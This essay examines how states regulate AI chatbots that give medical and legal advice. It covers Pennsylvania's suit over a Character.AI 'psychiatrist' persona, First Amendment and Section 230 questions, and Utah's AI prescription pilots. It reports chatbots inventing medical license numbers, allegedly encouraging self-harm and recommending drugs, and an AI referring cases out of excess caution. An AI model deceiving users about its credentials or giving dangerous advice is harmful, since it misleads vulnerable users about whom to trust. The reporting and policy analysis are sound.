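A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account on a chatbot site and searched for "psychiatry." He chose "Emilie," one of many characters, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could assess if medication might help, the chatbot replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor."

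The character, Emilie, claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a British registration in psychiatry. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed a license there too, along with "a stint in Philadelphia," and then gave a license number, PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical license number. By April 17, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. That is a count of interactions, not people, and most of those users may never have asked about a license.

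The Medical Practice Act prohibits practicing medicine, or attempting to offer to practice it, without a license. According to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026), the state argues that using the title of psychiatrist to hold oneself out as authorized to practice is already unauthorized practice. If the court agrees, the state will not have to prove that Emilie diagnosed or treated anyone. The act also lets a court stop unlawful practice without evidence that it injured someone. The Shapiro Administration is seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

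The company says its users' characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying." It points to prominent disclaimers in every chat telling users that a character is not a real person and not to rely on it for professional advice. Dechert describes a further argument that a user who has been told an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

That argument would be stronger against a user seeking damages than against a state that does not have to prove injury. The disclaimers could still help the company argue that there was no holding out. An actor who plays a doctor on television does not practice medicine, even if the script includes a license number. But an actor does not ask viewers about their symptoms and offer to assess them, and Emilie's page told the user to play the patient. The company can also argue that it never claimed to be a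 psychiatrist itself. The state's theory is that the company practiced medicine by "allowing" the character to make the claim, so the court may have to decide whether a company is responsible for words its software produced in a role that a user wrote.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the injunction. Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy, as Dupré (2026) reported in October in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so Pennsylvania could probably continue its suit. Whether it would gain much depends on whether the site stays in business.

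### The same claim on other sites

Other chatbots have made false claims like Emilie's. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, described a test of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots for the nonprofit newsroom Spotlight PA. The reporter picked an existing character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create a doctor, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when prompted. "Dr. Jenna," a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 1,300 followers, gave the number 12345.

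Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. This suggests that companies can prevent such claims without making their chatbots useless for health questions, so a ban should place little burden on them.

The test shows that false claims are easy to obtain, but it doesn't show how often they mislead anyone. A Replika character said it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a license number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor, and a user who does that presumably knows that the claim came from their own prompt. Someone who finds Talkie's Dr. Jenna on a list has done nothing to create the credential. New York's exception for users who get around safeguards could therefore protect Replika, but it would be hard for Talkie to use in Dr. Jenna's case.

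Kindroid said that a model playing a physician invents a license number the same way it would invent a patient's history, and that it cannot look anything up in the state's registry. That is a fair description of how these models work. It also explains regulators' concern, because a user cannot tell an invented number from a real one without checking the registry. Kindroid and Replika both said their products do not offer medical services. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, doubted that users take in disclaimers, and there is separate evidence on that question.

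### Why attorneys general turn to consumer protection law

In Pennsylvania, the department that oversees licensing brought the case. Attorneys general more often use consumer protection statutes, which generally forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. They can enforce these statutes themselves, whereas professional boards often enforce the rules against unlicensed practice.

A consumer protection case also avoids the question of whether software can practice medicine. An invented license number is a false statement about a product, whether or not a court considers the conversation around it medical practice. The same statute covers false claims to be a doctor, a lawyer or a financial adviser. Tennessee's legislators took this approach with SB 1580, making a breach of it a violation of the state's existing consumer protection act, which already provided penalties and a right to sue.

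These statutes also cover harm that doesn't involve false professional titles. Kentucky sued Character Technologies under consumer protection and privacy law over harm to minors. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the state's recently unredacted allegations include chatbots encouraging users to starve and harm themselves. A rule against posing as a doctor would not apply to a chatbot that did this in the role of a friend or classmate.

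The drawback is that deception usually depends on how a reasonable consumer would understand the whole presentation. Clearly labeling a character as fictional therefore helps a company defend itself, whereas New York's bill rules out that defense.

States have also begun to sue OpenAI. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) lists a suit by Florida and a group of state suits filed on October 14, 2026. ChatGPT did not claim to have a license in Spotlight PA's test, and behavior like that would be difficult to use as evidence that it poses as a professional. Pennsylvania's theory fits sites that let users create doctor characters much better than it fits a general-purpose chatbot.

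### Honest chatbots can still give dangerous advice

The main weakness of the narrow view is that a chatbot can give wrong medical advice without lying about what it is. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* summarizes a suit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says that it led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. If his account is right, the advice would have been just as dangerous with a disclaimer that ChatGPT is not a doctor. Neither AB 489 nor New York's rewritten bill would apply unless the chatbot had also implied that it held a license. New York's original bill might have applied, but it would also have discouraged accurate answers to the same kinds of questions.

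Supporters of title rules can reply that adults take unlicensed advice all the time, from relatives, books and websites, and that honesty about the source lets them decide how far to trust it. This argument is strongest when people can check the advice or have time to get a second opinion. It is weaker when patients cannot judge the adviser's skill, which was Justice Field's reason for licensing in Dent v. West Virginia. Telling patients that an adviser has no license removes one false reason for trust, but it does not help them judge the adviser's skill, and they may still misplace their trust because an answer is fluent and confident.

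The rules also leave most ordinary use unchanged. If the best-known general-purpose chatbots already avoid claiming licenses, a ban on false claims will change little for someone who asks one of them about chest pain. It will do more for the people, including many teenagers, who confide in companion characters. Character.AI alone has over twenty million monthly users.

None of this justifies letting chatbots claim licenses they don't have. A rule against such claims is easy to follow and fairly easy to enforce, and it is hard to think of a legitimate service that needs a chatbot to deceive patients about its credentials. Fiction needs some protection, since a novelist may want a chatbot to play a surgeon, but a court can distinguish a scene in a story from an offer to assess the user's own depression.

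It is less clear whether a title rule is enough. Roberts and others who want only a narrow statute would leave injuries like the pastor's to general law, such as negligence and product liability. That may prove adequate, but according to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of late October 2026.

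## The case for leaving AI advice outside licensing

Some people oppose even a title rule, which still singles out AI, and would keep licensing boards away from chatbots altogether. If a company's product displays false credentials, the state can sue under the fraud and deception laws that apply to everyone, and if the advice injures someone, that person can sue for negligence or over a defective product. Libertarian institutes and some technology companies defend all or much of this position. Some scholars of access to justice support one of its premises, that licensing keeps useful help from people who otherwise have none.

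### When the alternative is no advice

The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. In 2024, the federal Health Resources and Services Administration counted about 122 million people, more than a third of the population, in areas with too few mental health professionals. Neither figure measures how many people looked for help and failed to find it, since some people with legal problems never look for a lawyer and someone in a shortage area may still find a therapist online. But the gaps are so large that many people who ask a chatbot for advice probably have no professional to ask.

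Debt cases in New York show what can happen to people who go without legal advice. According to *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, these cases make up about a quarter of all suits in New York's courts, and the defendant never appears in 70 to 90 percent of them. The creditor then wins by default without proving anything, although many of the claims are "clearly meritless," and may take part of the defendant's wages or empty a bank account.

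In New York, people sued over a debt can answer by checking boxes on a one-page form. But one box is for "laches," the defense that a creditor waited unreasonably long to sue, and another is for a creditor's failure to "mitigate damages." The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to explain the form for free. One of them, John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, collected 114 signatures from people who wanted his help. Everyone in the court case over this plan agreed that the volunteers would be practicing law without a license.

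A chatbot can explain a legal defense such as laches for free at any hour. Its advice can be worse than a good lawyer's and still help defendants who would otherwise face a default judgment, as long as it leads to a better result than that.

The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur and 22 other empirical scholars filed a brief supporting Upsolve, as did the NAACP and the National Center for Access to Justice. But groups that serve the same clients disagreed. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* reports that a coalition of legal services organizations, consumer law experts and civil rights groups backed the state.

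Upsolve's supporters were also defending a much more carefully controlled service than a general-purpose chatbot. The volunteers would have trained before giving advice, kept to a guide that outside experts had reviewed, and promised to follow the state's rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The Pro Bono Institute's *Setback for Justice Advocates in Upsolve Litigation* stresses these safeguards. Someone could consistently want New York to allow Udo-Okon's advice and restrict ChatGPT's.

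### Whom licensing protects

Supporters of this view also argue that licensing shields license holders from competition. Will Rinehart told the Daily Herald that about a quarter of American jobs fall under some kind of professional licensing, so a large part of the economy is "regulated to be human-centric." In AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* (2025), he described the Illinois therapy act as a mixture of real safety concerns and economic protectionism.

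Licensing can keep out people whose skill nobody doubts. Shannon MacDonald, a cancer specialist in Massachusetts, treated an 18-month-old boy for a rare tumor. He is now a teenager in New Jersey, and his family wants to consult her by video if a scan shows something new. She needs a New Jersey license to do that. According to the plaintiffs in the Third Circuit's *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (2026), the license costs $550 in fees and takes three months on average. They also allege that nobody was harmed in the two years when the state relaxed its rules during the pandemic.

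If they are right, a second license adds little protection when a doctor already has one. That is a good argument for states to recognize one another's licenses. It is a much weaker argument for leaving chatbots unlicensed, because chatbots, unlike MacDonald, have not passed any state's tests.

Fraud and injury law have an advantage over a ban, which removes good advice along with the bad. A court hearing an injury suit does not need a general definition of therapy, because it can look at what the chatbot told one person and what happened next. A company whose product helps people and hurts nobody owes no damages.

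### NIFLA and professional speech

The legal argument for this view rests on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Most legal advice and all talk therapy consist of words. How closely a court examines a law that restricts words depends on the kind of restriction:

- A content-based law applies because of the topic or message. It usually faces strict scrutiny, under which the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
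- A viewpoint-based law goes further and favors one opinion over another. Courts almost never allow it.
- A content-neutral law restricts speech for some other reason. It faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needs an important interest and may not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Laws that do not restrict protected speech usually need only a rational basis, which is easy to show.

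Some lower courts used to treat professionals' speech to their clients as a separate category with less protection. The Supreme Court rejected that category in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (NIFLA, 2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which oppose abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that the requirement was not exempt from close review just because the speakers held licenses.

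The justices kept two exceptions. A state may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech and may regulate professional conduct even if that incidentally restricts speech. A surgeon must describe the risks of an operation, for example, because operating without consent would be an assault. The Court also left room for other exceptions if a state could show a long tradition of similar regulation.

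### Chiles and talk therapy

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, which covers any attempt to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The Supreme Court ruled for her 8 to 1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* on March 31, 2026.

Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it a treatment, and that the First Amendment "is no word game." The law also favored one viewpoint, because it let Chiles help a gay client accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. The justices therefore told the lower courts to reconsider the case under much stricter review than they had used.

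Colorado also cited the tradition of licensing and malpractice law. Gorsuch replied that the first state bill to license counselors apparently dates only from 1976, and that licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications rather than dictated what a professional may think. He objected less to malpractice suits, because a patient who sues has to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, and this requirement restricts speech less than a law that punishes the words alone. His reasoning gives some encouragement to those who favor relying on injury law.

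Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed but wrote that a law restricting what counselors say without favoring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question" and might not face strict scrutiny. Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, thought the state was regulating medical care and restricting speech only incidentally. A critic writing for SCOTUSblog asked whether states could still regulate professional speech effectively. Kagan's concurrence suggests they often could, although only two justices signed it.

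### Upsolve and legal advice

The Second Circuit had ruled on Upsolve's volunteers about six months earlier. New York argued that the volunteers would break the law by applying legal knowledge to a client's case, which happens before anyone speaks. The judges rejected this because a volunteer who worked out the right answer and kept quiet would break no law. The ban on unauthorized practice applied only when the volunteer told the client the answer, so it restricted speech.

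But the judges also held that the ban was content-neutral. It applied equally to advice for creditors and debtors, and it left people free to publish legal guides. The ban depended on the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of the speech, namely advice to a particular client. The judges canceled an order that had protected Upsolve and told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

Upsolve has kept losing since then. In March 2026 the trial court held that the volunteers have no First Amendment right to carry out their plan, in an opinion excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). On March 30, the day before it decided Chiles, the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal from the Second Circuit's ruling, which does not mean it endorsed that ruling (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026).

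Upsolve has appealed again, with support from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Manhattan Institute, which backed the earlier petition, argued that narrow, spoken legal advice is "just speech." In *Appeals Court Blocks Innovative Program Helping New Yorkers Fight Debt Collection Lawsuits* (2025), the Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represents Upsolve, accuses licensing boards of wielding "censorship power."

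### The telehealth ruling and the long tradition

On August 31, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the state's license rule in MacDonald's case, but its reasoning differed from the Second Circuit's. The judges held that the rule is content-based because it bars doctors from conveying particular messages, namely diagnoses and treatment recommendations, without a license. They also followed Chiles in refusing to call the rule a regulation of conduct.

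The Third Circuit avoided strict scrutiny, which would normally have applied, by relying on the history of medical licensing. Henry VIII gave London's Royal College of Physicians the power to license doctors in 1518, when physicians mostly talked and left manual work to surgeons and apothecaries. New York and New Jersey had licensing laws before the Revolution, and nearly every state had one by the 1830s. Most states then repealed them, but by 1898 all had them again. The judges concluded that such laws can coexist with free speech, partly because unlicensed people may still debate medicine in public.

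The historical evidence for the conclusion is mixed. States rarely enforced the early laws, and many of those laws only stopped unlicensed doctors from suing for their fees. The judges admitted that the founding generation was undecided and relied mainly on the period since the late 1800s. The rule passed even intermediate scrutiny because its fees and paperwork were only a slight burden on doctors who already held licenses elsewhere, so the judges did not decide which lower standard applies.

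### How the rulings apply to chatbots

None of this helps an AI company unless a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. The Chiles case did not settle that question, because Chiles is a human counselor and nobody in her case asked whether text from a model is anyone's speech. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues in *SCOTUS to Colorado* that the case did settle it, because the Constitution protects everyone's right to speak. A federal judge was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech when she let most of Garcia v. Character Technologies proceed in 2025. Companies can make the better arguments that people choose how a model answers and that users have their own right to receive information.

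The developer xAI made a version of the first argument in April 2026, when it sued over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) reports that xAI objected to having to change its staff's editorial decisions about its model. Colorado repealed the disputed provisions a month later, which left the suit's future uncertain. Graves and his colleagues at the law firm O'Melveny think courts may still limit Chiles to cases with similar facts.

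If a court does treat the output as speech, a ban on therapy by chatbots, like the one in Illinois, would be the kind of law most vulnerable to challenge. After NIFLA and Chiles, the state could not defend it by calling therapy professional speech or conduct. Before Chiles was decided, Rinehart suggested that it might give challengers a roadmap against the Illinois act. But the act does not favor any opinion about therapy, so it raises the question Kagan left open. Under Upsolve, it would probably face intermediate scrutiny.

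Illinois would also want to use the Third Circuit's historical argument, but it would have trouble because doctors have been licensed for centuries and counselors for only about fifty years. The Third Circuit expressly declined to decide what other speech the medical tradition covers. A state therefore has a stronger case for stopping a chatbot from diagnosing a tumor than for stopping one from comforting someone after a breakup.

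The burden also differs, because MacDonald could get a New Jersey license by paying a fee and filling in forms, whereas software cannot get an Illinois license at all. A company would argue that a ban therefore burdens far more speech than necessary, since the state could require warnings or testing instead. Illinois could answer that a company may still offer therapy by hiring licensed people to conduct it. Still, licensing laws can fail intermediate scrutiny. The Second Circuit noted that in August 2025 another appeals court had found one unconstitutional under that standard.

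A title law is much safer. Fraud is one of the traditional categories of speech that states may punish, and none of the four rulings casts doubt on that. A chatbot that claims a false license while offering to assess a user's depression comes close to fraud. But in Chiles the justices cited an earlier case in which the Court refused to let the government extend the rules on fraud and defamation to false statements in general. A title law could run into that objection if it punished a clearly labeled fictional character in a hospital drama for calling itself a doctor.

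A rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is AI fits NIFLA's exception for factual, uncontroversial information, which Chiles repeated. Upsolve and the telehealth case did not involve disclosures. But in NIFLA the Court also struck down a California rule that required unlicensed pregnancy centers to post a notice that they were unlicensed. The state had shown only a hypothetical need for the notice, and the centers might have had to print 29 words in as many as 13 languages in their advertisements. Utah's requirement of a simple notice at a few points in a conversation looks safe by comparison, but a court might strike down a rule that attached a long warning to every answer.

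### Federal limits on state law

Companies that lose in state legislatures can also seek help from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with laws the administration considers onerous could also lose some federal broadband money. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A judge would have to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

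One of the grounds the order proposed for challenging state laws is that they interfere with interstate commerce. The telehealth ruling makes that argument harder to use against licensing rules. The Third Circuit rejected the same objection from MacDonald because New Jersey treats in-state and out-of-state doctors alike, and because states have traditionally regulated medicine.

Congress could override state laws directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covers state laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Illinois could argue that its act restricts who offers therapy, not the development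 of models. Nevada's rule on what a company programs AI to do would be more vulnerable, and California's title law might be too, because it names developers.

A Senate draft seems to go further. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Even a broad override of "AI laws" might leave Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act in force, since the act does not mention AI. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by then. Any bill that does not pass by early January lapses with this Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

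### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act (1996) could matter more than any of these drafts. It generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts bad medical advice on a forum, an injured reader can usually sue the user but not the forum. Section 230 also blocks state laws that conflict with this immunity.

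Whether Section 230 protects an AI company depends on who provided the words. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A company that trained the model and runs it seems at least partly responsible for a sentence that no human wrote. In Pennsylvania's case, a user may have written the description of Emilie as a doctor of psychiatry, but Character.AI's software produced the license number. Section 230 might protect the company from liability for the description but not for the number.

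Companies can reply that a model rearranges other people's text in response to a user's prompt, much as a search engine shows excerpts from websites. This argument works best when a chatbot quotes a page it has found, and works badly when it invents a license number. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting other people's material and would not be protected, but his remark does not bind any court.

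If Section 230 covered a chatbot's answers, it would block many negligence suits along with state licensing rules, largely removing the remedy that was supposed to replace licensing. The free-speech argument against licensing raises a similar problem. Stronger First Amendment protection for a chatbot's advice would make it harder to sue over that advice, even if the Supreme Court is right that malpractice rules leave speakers more room than bans do.

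### Bad advice and late remedies

Advice that misleads people can be worse than no advice. The Daily Herald describes a February 2025 study from the University of California at Berkeley in which chatbots sometimes encouraged harmful behavior, for example by recommending methamphetamine to a hypothetical addict. Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists* quotes Representative Bob Morgan, a sponsor of the Illinois act, as saying that people in crisis had turned to AI and "were pushed toward dangerous, even lethal, behaviors." The study is old by the standards of AI, and Morgan's statement does not show how often this happens. But users who cannot recognize such advice face the problem that licensing was meant to solve.

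The strength of the access argument depends on what the user would have done without the AI. A New Yorker who was going to ignore a debt suit has little to lose from an imperfect explanation of the form. If Nippon Life's account is right, Graciela Dela Torre, who had already settled and had her attorney's answer, would have been better off doing nothing. For the Florida pastor who sued OpenAI, the alternative was a doctor, so the shortage of professionals does not justify the advice he says he got.

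Injury lawsuits also start only after someone is hurt, while licensing keeps some incompetent people from ever seeing a client. The prospect of paying damages can make companies careful in advance, but only if they expect to lose cases, and courts have not yet given chatbot companies much reason to expect that.

Many injured users would never sue. Lawyers may take a case over a death for a share of the damages, but few would do so for a tenant who lost a $900 deposit because a chatbot got a deadline wrong. That tenant may have asked the chatbot because a lawyer cost too much. People who cannot afford legal advice usually cannot afford to sue over a small loss caused by bad advice, so they would depend on a public agency or a class action to take up the claim.

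## The case for authorizing AI systems to practice

A patient can take a complaint against a doctor to a licensing board without paying a lawyer. Some physicians and health-policy scholars want patients to have similar recourse against AI. They would have the government test AI systems, authorize those that pass to do specific professional work, and withdraw the authorization from any that do it badly. Unlike the sponsors of the Illinois therapy act, they don't think the work has to stay with humans, but they want the advice checked before anyone is injured.

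The most detailed proposal, *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025), suggests licensing medical AI much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who work under a doctor's supervision or in collaboration with one. Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have since endorsed the idea, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. They think licensing matters most for systems that plan and carry out tasks without human supervision.

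### What each part of a license would become

Doctors must earn an accredited degree and pass national board examinations. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* explains that AI would instead take technical tests of each skill it is supposed to have. Examiners could infer less from a model's good score than from a doctor's. They can ask a medical graduate a few hundred questions and assume a lot about what they didn't ask, because the graduate has also spent years in classrooms and hospitals. A model may get hard questions right and then fail an easy one, and it may have seen published questions in training. But examiners could test a model on tens of thousands of unpublished cases, more than any human candidate could complete.

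The AI would then go through a supervised pilot at accredited hospitals, much like a residency. Its license would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients, and with how much independence. Each hospital could set narrower limits and switch the model off if its results fell below a threshold. A general-purpose chatbot answers whatever people ask, so its developer would have to make it decline medical requests outside its scope or pass them to a human.

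Bressman and colleagues propose testing AI systems every year with updated tests. Yearly testing may be enough for doctors, whose skills change slowly, but a developer may update its model every few weeks, so the version that passed could be replaced within a month. A license would make more sense if it covered one version and the developer had to repeat the tests on each new version before releasing it.

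Discipline is harder because a model has no legal personality. It cannot own money, so nobody can fine it or sue it, and it has no career to lose. Under the proposal, a board could put an AI system on probation, order a patch, or suspend or revoke its license, but in practice each order would bind the company. Suspending a model would also cut off all its users, whereas suspending a doctor affects only that doctor's patients. That would stop a dangerous fault everywhere, but a board might hesitate to suspend a model over a fault that harms very few people.

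Liability would depend on how independently the AI works. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk functions, and the developer would be liable for lower-risk functions that the AI performs more independently. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* suggests that a clear division of liability would allow an insurance market for AI to develop.

Ideally, a new federal board would oversee AI systems authorized to practice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would still assess products before they go on sale, so that developers would not have to apply to fifty states. State medical boards would handle discipline.

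### How an AI renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah is already testing parts of this approach with patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs a regulatory sandbox that lets firms offer services the rules would otherwise forbid, under supervision and with data reporting. According to the office's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, a company must first show that it has the skill and money to run the product responsibly and that the likely benefits outweigh the risks. The office and the agency that regulates the field must then both sign the agreement. A test can last up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

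The first clinical test involves Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. Since January 2026, its AI has handled prescription renewals for about 190 common drugs, including blood pressure medicines, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

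A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, lab tests and recent changes in health. It can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician to take over.

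Physician review decreases in three phases. Under the original agreement, physicians would approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, review every renewal after it was issued for the next 1,000, and then check 5 to 10 percent each month. The state later tightened the first phase, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. Under the old rule, a good record with blood pressure pills could also have ended advance review for antidepressants. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

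### The first results

In an early status report on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office wrote that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

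Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, all from the phase in which a physician must approve every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other cases, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time. The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to physicians, who thought it had been overly cautious in 31 percent of them.

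These figures are encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. In the 97 percent figure, a renewal also counted as appropriate if either physician accepted it, even when the other wanted more information.

A bigger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might have missed it too and agreed with the software. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a related objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the system cannot. The American College of Physicians warned Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. Better evidence would come from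 comparing patients' health over time with that of similar people whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

### Why the medical board wanted to stop the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after it went live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that at every refill a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions and check that the drug still works. Otherwise, they warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen's *Letter to the Utah Department of Commerce* also called for a suspension.

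State officials refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. It also suggested that board members had bypassed the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

The pilot's physician review addressed the board's immediate worry but not its argument, because the pilot is meant to end advance review. The strength of that argument depends on how carefully doctors renew prescriptions now. Doctronic claimed in its application that clinicians often renew them without contacting the patient. If so, software that asks about side effects every time could improve on ordinary practice, even if it falls short of the reassessment the board described. The office made a similar comparison in its May 2026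 *Policy Memorandum*, which considered whether the AI should need access to patients' health records in light of the information clinicians usually have when they renew a drug.

The board has since set up a working group that meets with the office and comments on new proposals. This is sensible, because the state had been testing a replacement for part of doctors' work without first consulting the board, which advises it on licensing doctors.

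### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and let AI start treatment. Patients can use an app from Nolla Health to get a first prescription for acne without an office visit, starting at $4.99 a month. The software assesses photos of the patient's face and their answers to medical questions, then chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Starting treatment is harder than renewing a prescription because no doctor has already made the diagnosis, but a poor choice of acne cream is less dangerous than a mistake with a blood thinner.

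In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, physician review again has three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). In the first, which is limited to 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterward each day. In the third, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

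The office's FAQ describes the stages differently. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, a pilot must show at least 95 percent agreement between physicians and the AI across hundreds of cases, and the AI must not have missed any condition that should have stopped a prescription. Later reviews are less frequent than in the press accounts, taking place weekly at first and then monthly on a sample of at least 10 percent. A performance requirement protects patients much better than a patient count, since even a mediocre system will eventually treat 100 patients.

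Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's treatment recommendations in real cases, a company figure that predates the Utah pilot. If a serious injury occurs during the pilot, Nolla must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy. All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). An earlier pilot tests whether dental hygienists with an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

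### Permission without a license

Utah's office says that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession." Each prescription goes out under a human physician's name and license, and the company must insure itself against claims over the AI's mistakes or show that it can pay them. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that this insurance closes the gap in accountability. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient will be paid, but an insurer doesn't have a licensing board's power to investigate a complaint or stop the next bad prescription.

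The physician's name may also provide less accountability than it seems to. In the Doctronic agreement, the state promised not to enforce several rules on unlicensed practice and unprofessional conduct against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. That is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance in its FAQ that the standards for responsible professionals are "untouched." The physician or the company could still face a malpractice suit. But once advance review ends, no license holder might face discipline if the AI gets a routine renewal wrong.

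The state's main sanction is to end the agreement, which it can do at any time for any reason. That is a stronger power than a medical board has over a doctor, who is usually entitled to a hearing. But the sanction works only if officials find out about mistakes, and for that they depend heavily on the company's monthly reports and their own audits.

### Law firms that run on software

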